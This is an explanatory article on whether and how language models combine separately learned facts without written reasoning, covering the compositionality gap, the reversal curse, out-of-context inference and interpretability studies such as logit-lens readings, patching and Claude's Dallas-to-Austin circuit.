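# How language models combine learned facts and reasoning patterns, and whether that is understanding

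## What does it mean for a language model to combine what it has learned?

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. ChatGPT and Claude run on large ones. A model composes when it joins two or more facts or reasoning steps that it learned separately to produce an answer. For example, one training document may give the name of a man's wife, and another may give the year she was born. If the model then completes "his wife was born in" with the right year, although no training document put the two facts together, it may have joined them itself. Machine-learning researchers study how this happens by training small models on invented facts and by examining the internal workings of large ones. Philosophers and cognitive scientists approach it through an older dispute about whether a neural network (a web of simple computing units whose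 connections are adjusted by training) can combine ideas as people do.

### Prediction, parameters and layers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the phrase "so long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and very little to "wasn't". To write a whole sentence, the system picks one token, appends it to the input and predicts again.

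In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers used in its calculations, to make the correct token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. Nobody enters facts by hand. If the network learns to give a high probability to "Virginia Woolf" after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", the adjustments have stored that fact somewhere in the parameters. Later stages, which train the model to follow instructions or to solve problems with checkable answers, adjust the same parameters.

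A trained language model processes every prompt through the same sequence of steps. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them with its own parameters. In a transformer, the standard design of current language models, each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (often called an "MLP") transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token.

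Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, which limits how a model can combine what it has learned. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that a look-up in the tenth layer can't use a result that the model doesn't compute until the twentieth.

### In the weights and in the prompt

A model can draw a fact from its weights (a loose name for its parameters) or from its prompt. When it continues "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", the fact comes from the weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. If the false sentence "The capital of Poland is London" comes before a question about Poland's capital, the weights and the prompt support different answers. Yu and colleagues designed that test in 2023, and Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated it on 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?*. Larger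 models tended to favour the weights, with big differences between model families. Rewording the question could by itself shift the balance by tens of percentage points, so it is rarely safe to describe any of these models as favouring its weights in general.

Their introduction gives a less artificial example. Argentina held the men's football world title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that match has Argentina stored in its weights as the champion, but one sentence about the final in the prompt can supply the updated fact.

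The two stores also differ in how long they last. Training changes the weights, while a prompt changes only the context and the activations, the temporary numbers that a forward pass computes. What a model learns from a prompt is lost by the next conversation, as Jurafsky and Martin note. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls knowledge in the weights "parametric memory" and information that the model carries over from the context "activation memory."

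Where a fact is stored in the weights depends on the model, and it is probably spread across many numbers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) proposed that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers take in numbers that encode a subject and put out properties of that subject, which attention then copies to the end of the text. This account has more or less held up for GPT-type models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that the associations in Alibaba's Qwen models are concentrated in attention instead.

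### A question with two hops

The standard example comes from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). The sentences "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" each state an atomic fact, a single relation between a subject and one other item. Asking a model to complete "Barack's wife was born in" poses a two-hop question, because the answer needs both facts in sequence, with the first supplying the subject of the second. Michelle is the bridge entity because she connects Barack to 1964, though the question never names her.

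It helps to write a relation as a function, something that takes one item and returns another. Let r₁ be "the wife of" and r₂ "the birth year of", and let e₀ be Barack, e₁ Michelle and e₂ 1964. Then

r₁(e₀) = e₁ and r₂(e₁) = e₂, so r₂(r₁(e₀)) = e₂.

The answer to the composed question is r₂(r₁(e₀)). We have to apply r₁ first to find the wife, because r₂ takes her as its input and returns her birth year. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the notation to any number of hops. Each answer becomes the next input, so a chain of k hops has k − 1 bridge entities.

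The formula defines the right answer but not how a model reaches it. A network might find Michelle and then look up her birth year. Or, as Liu and colleagues observe, it might encode "the birth year of the wife of" as a single relation, without first finding Michelle. It might also take a shortcut, a route to the right answer that skips the composition. Many pages about the Obamas have "Barack" and "1964" within a few lines of each other, and a remembered association between the two would be enough to produce the answer.

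In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of shortcut by asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born. Reasoning through the question means finding her birth year, 1984, and then that year's host, the United States. But Johansson's name often appears near "United States", and so does the phrase "the country of", whoever the sentence is about. Either association gives the right answer without the year. A model is using a shortcut if it still answers correctly when part of the question is missing. By their analysis, 85% of the queries in one earlier test set were open to shortcuts, which is a reason to be wary of any score on questions about famous people.

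Experimenters guard against this with held-out combinations, which means they train the model on each part of a combination but not on the combination itself. In the running example, the training text would include both atomic sentences but not "Barack's wife was born in 1964". A success would prove less if the training text also contained "Malia's mother was born in 1964", because the model would have practiced using Michelle's birth year as a second hop, only with a different first hop. A harder test uses facts that appeared in training only on their own, never in any combination.

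That harder test measures systematicity, the ability to apply a rule to any suitable content, whether or not that content appeared under the rule in training. A model that has learned "the birth year of the wife of" from a thousand couples should be able to apply it to a new couple, given the two facts of who the wife is and when she was born. Small transformers trained from scratch have mostly failed to do this. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that they failed whenever the second fact had never served as a second hop in training.

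In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn built an argument on the systematicity of human thought. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) restates the idea with the example that someone can understand "John saw Mary" if and only if they can understand "Mary saw John". *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) reports that Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by holding that a word makes about the same contribution to every sentence it appears in, and that human mental representations have parts which recombine under structural rules. This is a stronger claim than one about behaviour. A network could in principle answer every question about the birth year of someone's wife correctly and still lack such representations, so a perfect test score would not settle whether it meets their standard.

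### Three things that share a name

Researchers use "composition" for at least three abilities, and results about one of them often get quoted as though they covered the others.

The narrowest kind is latent composition, in which the model combines facts within the forward pass, between the bottom layer and the top one, without writing out any intermediate step. For example, given the prompt "Barack's wife was born in", the model immediately outputs "1964". *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?", which doesn't name the friend, Thierry.

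A model can also write down its steps, which is called a chain of thought. Given the same question, it writes "Barack's wife is Michelle. Michelle was born in 1964", and then the answer. Once the model has written "Michelle", the next forward pass has the bridge entity as input from the first layer. In effect, the first fact has moved from the weights into the prompt, and the two-hop question has become two one-hop questions. This can make a very large difference. Balesni and colleagues trained models on an invented saga in which Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models had practised naming the birth city of a person's spouse with other couples. Asked about Russ's spouse, they did well when they wrote out the steps and no better than chance when they had to answer at once.

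The third ability concerns skills more than facts. A skill, such as using a metaphor or inserting an item in a list, is a reusable ability that can be combined with others. Asked for a one-sentence birthday toast to Michelle that contains a metaphor and a rhetorical question, a model might write, "Who but Michelle, the keel of this family, could have kept us all upright for so long?" The training text surely contained many examples of each, but perhaps never both in a one-sentence toast. This task has no bridge entity or fixed order of steps. The skills have to fit into the same few words without spoiling one another, and a judge must decide whether they do, since no single answer is correct. Success at this is weak evidence that the same model can find 1964 in one forward pass.

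### Why a right answer needs explaining

How language models combine facts is puzzling because they can't simply memorise every combination. Wang and colleagues built an artificial world of 2,000 entities, each the subject of 20 facts, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. Each fact leads to an entity with 20 facts of its own, so there are 800,000 two-hop questions, which chain two facts together, and 16 million three-hop questions. A large model might well have room for that many answers, but each further hop multiplies the total by 20. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) found that the number of facts small transformers can store grows only in proportion to their parameters. Human writing also leaves most combinations unstated, so even a model with unlimited room could not memorise them from text.

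A model therefore cannot have stored every combination. This does not show that it composed any particular answer, and the real Barack question is poor evidence either way because so many biographies cover it. But if a model answers many held-out combinations correctly, at a rate well above guessing, and the experimenters have ruled out shortcuts, memorized answers cannot explain the result.

People disagree about what to call the ability that remains. It is apparent understanding, meaning that an observer would take the behaviour as a sign of understanding but its cause is still open. On one view, understanding is built from parts like these, so a system that has the fact about the marriage and the fact about the birth, and can apply one to the result of the other in new cases, has at least the beginnings of understanding. On the other view, the network matches patterns and splices them.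 It has processed countless sentences of the form "so-and-so's wife was born in" and fills the frame with associated material, a method that works near the training data and breaks down further away. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, poses much the same choice for language ability in general, between abstraction and "surface-level statistical patterns". Researchers can disagree even about the same system. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued that a network trained by their method matches human systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that network, found that it struggled with rules even slightly unlike its training examples, and concluded that the challenge of 1988 remains unmet. The disagreement is partly about evidence of this sort and partly about how much a system must do,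 and by what means, to count as understanding.

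## Can a model join two facts it learned separately?

Language models can combine two separately learned facts without writing out intermediate steps, but they do this much less reliably than they recall either fact alone. The size of the gap depends on the kind of fact and how the model learned it. Researchers took several years to establish this because the easiest experiments don't show whether a model combined the facts or had already memorized the answer.

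### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the standard measure of this problem, the compositionality gap. It is the share of composed questions a model gets wrong among those whose component facts it answers correctly. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge. The models often got both facts right but the composed question wrong.

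Suppose a model is given 100 two-hop questions, and for 80 of them it correctly answers separate questions about each of the two facts. If it gets 48 of those 80 two-hop questions right and misses 32, the gap is 32/80 = 40%. The other 20 don't count, because a model that can't name Barack's wife can't combine that fact with her birth year. The denominator matters when comparing papers. Dividing the same 32 failures by all 100 questions would give 32%, and a model that had learned fewer facts could then have a smaller gap.

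Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink as the models grew, and Karmim and colleagues note that it persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters. If knowing more facts were enough to make a model better at combining them, the larger models should have combined more of what they knew. GPT-3 is now an old model, but *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* found the gap again in versions of Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on tasks such as naming the capital of the country a park is in.

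Small recent models show this gap too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of one to two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. Qwen3-1.7B could recall both facts in every chain but answered only 12 of the 20 composed questions correctly, again a gap of 40%. It got 14 right with a different phrasing, so a test this small gives only a rough figure. The typical mistake was to answer with the bridge entity. For example, a model might answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, as if it had completed the first hop and stopped.

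One of the 20 chains runs from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. A model has almost certainly learned to associate "Eiffel Tower" with "Paris" directly, so it can answer correctly without using the link through France. Such an answer counts as a success when the gap is calculated, so the gap may well understate how often composition fails.

### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES to deal with this, and published it in the peer-reviewed Findings of the ACL in 2025. They excluded every query whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. They also removed cases where a model might have guessed the answer or got it from only part of the question.

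The result depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models reached 80% on what Yang and colleagues call latent composability when the bridge was a country, but no model exceeded 5% when it was a year. The question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics has a year, 1984, as its bridge, so it belongs to the type for which models almost never combined the two facts. An average over the whole dataset would have hidden this difference.

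One plausible reason countries are so much easier is that ordinary text constantly states further facts about a country (its capital, its currency, its language) and less often about a year. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that small models composed facts reliably only when the second hop stayed within what training had covered.

Even with careful selection, SOCRATES may also include some answers that the model remembered, because filtering them out depends on how well the experimenters know the training text. Balesni and colleagues point out that filtering documents at the scale of a pretraining corpus is notoriously difficult, and they avoided the problem by making up the facts.

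### Two invented facts, or one

The first version of their paper, in 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*. The later version is more mixed, and describes language models as "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning". Experiments support both descriptions.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller body of new text. The text described 693 invented chains of two facts, such as one linking Russ to his spouse Hay and Hay to her birth city, Showing. For 450 of the chains, the models trained on both single facts and on the two-hop question, answered both directly and step by step. For the other 243, they trained only on the single facts. Every question had 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 question-answer pairs. The researchers then tested the models on the two-hop questions about the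 243 chains.

All four models learned the single facts but scored at chance on these questions when they answered without writing out steps. In the two models whose probabilities the experimenters could inspect, the right city received about as much probability as a city taken from some other question. The models therefore had no weak preference for the right answer that a better prompt might have strengthened. They recalled the facts and had practised on 450 examples of this type of question, so neither missing knowledge nor unfamiliarity can explain the failure.

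The order in which the layers store the facts doesn't seem to explain the failure on its own. A forward pass can't use the bridge entity to look up a fact in a layer it has already left, but if facts were spread at random over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have scored around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones. This didn't help, and neither did an extra training signal that rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity partway through the pass.

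Putting the two facts together did help. In one version, each training document contained both facts of a chain. In another, the model wasn't fine-tuned, and the prompt contained the facts along with those of ten irrelevant chains. Llama scored above zero in both cases without writing steps. The prompt result shows that the model can follow a two-hop question in a single pass. The shared-document result is weaker evidence, because if "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" in the same document, the model can learn to predict one from the other, which is the sort of shortcut the experiment was meant to exclude.

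The clearest success came from combining invented facts with real ones. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts that tied fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, or when it was released, so the model had to supply the second fact from pretraining. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step. Dividing 20 by 65 suggests that it combined the facts in a little under a third of the cases where it knew both, though this is a rough estimate from averages. Its accuracy was well above chance, and no pretraining document could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, because she was invented for the fine-tuning.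 The result shows that language models can sometimes combine separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning.

It is still unclear why models got 20% right in the mixed case and nothing when both facts were invented. In the paper's preliminary tests, the number of passes through the data, the learning rate and the use of paraphrases did not explain the difference. If fine-tuning stored facts in a form that can't be combined, the mixed case should have failed too. But in all 17 mixed datasets, the invented fact was the first hop. Pretraining had included many sentences with Scala as the subject, while Hay had appeared only as somebody's spouse and a native of one city. Perhaps a model can use a newly taught fact to reach the bridge entity, but has trouble recalling a second fact about a bridge entity it barely knows. The mixed experiment is consistent with this but doesn't test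 it, because it never put the invented fact second.

Whether a model can combine a fact with others also seems to depend on how the fact was written into its weights. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) compared methods for editing a fact so that its subject leads to a new bridge entity. Models edited by ordinary fine-tuning or one of two other methods correctly answered 36 to 45% of two-hop questions when their internal state at the bridge mostly resembled the new entity, and 14 to 24% when it didn't. A method designed to produce that resemblance reached up to 71%, and facts written this way were combined more often than facts the model already had. "Curse" is therefore too strong a word for fully pretrained models. Small models trained from scratch seem to do worse. Karmim and colleagues' models recalled 97% of single facts but combined almost none about people who had appeared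 only in single facts during training. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), accuracy on unpractised cases rose during training and then declined.

### The reversal curse

A related failure involves only one fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", but the models could not answer when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They had learned to produce the description from the name, but this did not help them produce the name from the description.

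The largest GPT-3 model failed completely when it had to reverse the order it had learned. When training put the description first, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When training put the name first, it produced the description from the name 50% of the time (a whole description is harder to match exactly), but the name from the description 0% of the time. It gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes, more paraphrases, a much larger dataset, and extra training facts that appeared in both orders, but none of these helped.

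They found a similar imbalance in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't identify her son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names appeared in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without any such training had the same imbalance.

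As with two-hop questions, the difficulty disappears when the fact is in the prompt, and GPT-4 can then reverse the statement. So the model can make the inference, but it hasn't stored the fact in a form that it can recall in either direction.

Only some facts have a reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes the trained fact as A R B and the reversed one as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. "Barack's wife is Michelle" reverses to "Michelle's husband is Barack". "Michelle was born in 1964" has no such reversal, because many people were born in 1964. A model that answered "Michelle" whenever someone asked who was born that year would be making a different mistake from failing to reverse a fact.

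Later work has found causes and remedies. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their reversals. They argue that more ordinary text would not be enough, even at trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks by changing its fine-tuning data. The problem seems to lie more in word order than in logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled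 data to separate the two, and concluded that its models had learned how inverse relations work. After training on both orders, the models did almost equally well in each.

The reversal curse is therefore a consequence of how most models are trained, and a different training method can remove it. It's less clear that a model trained this way knows a fact as a person does. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models that had learned to reverse facts and found little sign of a single representation serving both directions. Their measurements fit models that pass the test by storing what we would call one fact as two separate entries, one for each direction.

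### Facts that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can work out a fact that no single training document states but many together imply. They gave five real cities labels such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between these and known cities. One document might put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. A single distance narrows the location to a circle on the globe, and circles from several known cities cross at one point, in this case Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't copy the location of a near neighbour.

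After training the models on about 5,000 such statements per city, the researchers asked new kinds of questions, such as what country City 50337 is in and what people commonly eat there. The models did consistently better than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses, and could say that the city was Paris, with no written reasoning and none of the distances in the prompt. The food question is also a two-hop question of the mixed kind. The model has to connect the label to Paris using the new data, and Paris to its food using pretraining, which is the same arrangement that worked for Nadia and Scala.

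Four other tasks gave similar results. Models trained only on single coin flips could report a coin's bias, and those trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write down the function. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models have to infer something complex. GPT-3.5 failed completely on some functions, and GPT-4 did better on every task where they compared the two.

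Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt, again without written reasoning, than it did after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed the city task. The two-hop and reversal experiments showed the opposite pattern. The researchers had picked tasks that would show fine-tuning at its best, which may be part of the reason. But the experiments also differ in whether the conclusion helps the model predict its training text. Treating City 50337 as Paris improves thousands of predictions about distances, so training adjusts the weights in that direction. When a model trains separately on Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace, there is no similar pressure, because knowing where Russ's spouse was born makes neither sentence easier to predict. If this is right, a model learns a conclusion during training only when it helps predict the training text.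 The same would apply to a reversed fact. None of these experiments tested the idea directly, though.

Researchers have since extended the work to what models can report about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options and found that some then described themselves as risky.

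### Newer models

No peer-reviewed or laboratory study appears to have tested, with controls for shortcuts, whether the leading models of 2026 can join two facts stored in their weights. The best available figures come from forum posts.

The most careful of these is Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from around the start of 2026. A typical question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt chose combinations that people are unlikely to have written about, and templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of the three-hop questions. With four hops, every model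 was at or near chance.

To get the two higher scores, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler contains no information about the answer but gives the network more positions at which to compute. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro fell to 46% on two hops and Opus 4 to 17%. Gemini's score is also in some doubt, because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it and marked any response that showed reasoning as wrong, but allows a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

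Even so, the improvement since GPT-4 is large, and many of the questions have a number or a year as the intermediate answer, a type on which the best models in SOCRATES scored 5%. The datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. But when Greenblatt put look-up tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 handled two and three hops perfectly. Even much stronger models, then, still combine facts better when the facts are in the prompt than when they have to recall them from their weights. Writing out the steps also still helps. It raised Opus 4.5's share of exact answers on the multi-hop questions of *Omanic* (2026) from 10% to 44.5%.

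For models released in 2026, *Think Fast* (2026) is the closest to a formal measurement. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the project tested 14 models up to GPT-5.5 on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason before answering. On a look-up task with a variable number of hops, the best models were reliable over five or six hops. But the task seems to supply the data in the prompt, so it tests following a chain through the prompt more than recalling one from the weights.

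OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to go further. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran most of the same benchmarks and reports much higher performance on the look-up task and others that need sequential steps. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* tests stored facts more directly. It puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, against two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its author suspects that looping, which sends a model's results back through the same layers, helps by giving the model another chance to look up a fact stored early in the network. These are informal estimates from a forum post. An outsider also can't check what Astra read in training, so fine-tuning it on invented couples like Russ and Hay would be a cleaner test.

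## What happens inside a model when it joins two facts?

When a language model answers a two-hop question in a single forward pass, it sometimes finds the bridge entity first and uses it to look up the answer. At other times it gives the right answer with no detectable trace of the bridge entity. The same model can use both routes, even for a single answer.

In 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues published an early search for the bridge, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They reasoned that a model taking two steps has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. To test the first step, they checked whether the model's internal recall of Wonder was stronger when the prompt described him indirectly than when it described somebody else. Researchers doing this sort of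 work need to read the temporary numbers inside a forward pass and find out which of them affect the answer.

### Reading a state: the logit lens

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the list of numbers at every position in the text, and a final step turns the finished list into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that final step to the unfinished list from an earlier layer.

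An experimenter runs the model on a prompt, saves the list of numbers after, say, layer 20, and passes it through the final step as if the later layers didn't exist. If h is the saved list, the reading is

softmax(W · norm(h)),

where norm rescales the list, W is the matrix that turns it into token scores (logits), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top tokens are what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

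The explanatory article *J-Space* (2026) tries this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the bridge is the spider and the answer is eight legs. In the lower layers shown, the lens gives vague continuations such as "been" and "not". After layer 26 "spider" and "legs" appear, and "eight" follows at layer 29. We would expect this if the model identified the animal and then recalled how many legs it has.

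But the word "spider" could be readable even if the model doesn't use it to reach the answer. Text about webs is usually text about spiders, so the association might raise that token's score whatever the question, while the model reaches "eight" another way. Similarly, "Michelle" might be readable in a sentence about Barack that has nothing to do with his wife. The lens can also miss things. It assumes that every layer encodes information in the same way as the last one, which is less true of earlier layers. It also scores single tokens, so researchers usually have to look for the first piece of a longer name.

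### Replacing a state: patching

Patching tests whether a state affects a model's answer by replacing it with a state from another run. Suppose an experimenter runs a model on "Barack's wife was born in" and it outputs 1964. They then run it on "Bill's wife was born in", which gives 1947, Hillary Clinton's birth year, and save the state at one layer and position. Finally, they run the Barack prompt again, replace the state at that layer and position with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run. If the model now outputs 1947, the saved state must have caused the change, because nothing else differs between the first and third runs. The logit lens can't show this because it doesn't change the computation.

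The answer doesn't have to flip completely for the effect to be measurable. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses the lead of one answer over the other. Let D be the score of the original answer minus the score of the rival answer, averaged over many prompts. The effect of a patch is

(D before − D after) / D before.

If 1964 scores 8 points higher than 1947 before the patch and 2 points higher after it, the effect is 75%. An effect above 100% means that 1947 scores higher than 1964 after the patch.

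Even if the answer flipped completely to 1947, the saved state might have contained Bill or the year itself rather than Hillary. Experimenters can rule out the year by taking the state from a prompt for a different fact about the bridge. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* does this with a task in which Llama 3 3B has to give the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, for example from "bogus" through "authentic" to "auténtico". The experimenters saved states from runs where the model had to give the opposite of another word in German, and inserted them into the Spanish runs. On average, the score of the original answer fell by 0.95, and the score of the other word's opposite in Spanish rose by 0.20. Since the inserted states came from German runs, they must have carried the opposite itself, at least in part. The German answer's score rose too, by 0.24, which suggests that the states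 also held something about the German translation.

### A country that the prompt never mentions

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* has a more convincing version of this test. Its prompts are lists such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and the right continuation is Ottawa. They name no country and don't state the task, so the model has to infer from the examples that it should give the capital of each city's country. Gemma-2-27B did this with high accuracy when given 20 examples.

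The experimenters then took states from prompts that paired universities with telephone codes. If the state contains a country, one saved from a prompt ending in EPFL, a Swiss university, should make the model follow "Birmingham," with Bern. Bern is not the right answer to either prompt, and the two prompts differ in both the kind of input and the kind of answer, sharing little beyond the intermediate step of identifying a country.

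When the experimenters patched two attention heads (units within a layer's attention part) in one layer, the predicted capital became the model's first choice in over 40% of cases and reached the top ten in at least 73%. Without the patch, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, seemed to encode whether the answer should be a capital or a telephone code. This looks a lot like composition, with one part of the network supplying Switzerland and a later part turning it into Bern.

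The same patch had little effect when the prompts contained only two examples, even though the output of the two heads already differed noticeably from country to country. The bridge could therefore be read from the heads' output when the answer hardly depended on it, so a reading alone could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the model was relying on the bridge. The smaller Gemma-2-2B had a weaker and noisier version of the mechanism, and was much less accurate.

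### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known example comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model identifies the state as Texas before it answers.

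Single units in a network usually respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues first built a replacement model. It approximates the feed-forward parts of Claude with 30 million features, most of which are inactive at any moment. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, and the researchers labelled each one by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others, and grouped features with similar meanings.

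In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals in general, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both activate features that promote the word "Austin".

This graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it against Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting its activity to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude produced words that weren't capitals.

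The researchers then replaced the intermediate fact, Texas, with California. They identified the features for California using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". When they ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas features suppressed and the California features activated, Claude answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so the new answer must have come from the change to the model's internal state. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required activating their features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into a computation about states.

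Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two steps. The blog post *claude thoughts* describes the "Dallas" features as also connecting directly to the features that promote "Austin". On the original prompt both routes favour the same word, so we can't tell from the correct answer which one produced it. In the swap they conflict, because "Dallas" still favours "Austin" while the California features favour "Sacramento". The model answered "Sacramento", but only after the researchers had set the strength of the California features by hand, so we can't infer how much each route contributes without that intervention.

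The graphs are also incomplete. The replacement model takes Claude's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why information moved from one position to another, and it includes error terms for whatever the features fail to capture. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because they don't have access to Claude's weights. However, *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose weights are public. That model also recalls the state, then the state's capital.

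### A bridge that comes too late

Models often fail to join two facts even when they know both. Biran and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). According to the summary in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, they found that models resolve the two hops in different layers and at different positions in the text. In the "Superstition" prompt, for example, a model might identify Stevie Wonder at the song title but need that information at the last word, where it predicts the answer. Moving the information there takes layers, and if it arrives after the layers that could recall Wonder's mother, the model can't use it to recall her.

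Back-patching tests this by saving a state from a deep layer, running the same prompt again, and inserting the state at a shallower layer, so that later layers process it again. This corrected some of the wrong answers. The models therefore had usable information on those questions, but it appeared too deep in the network.

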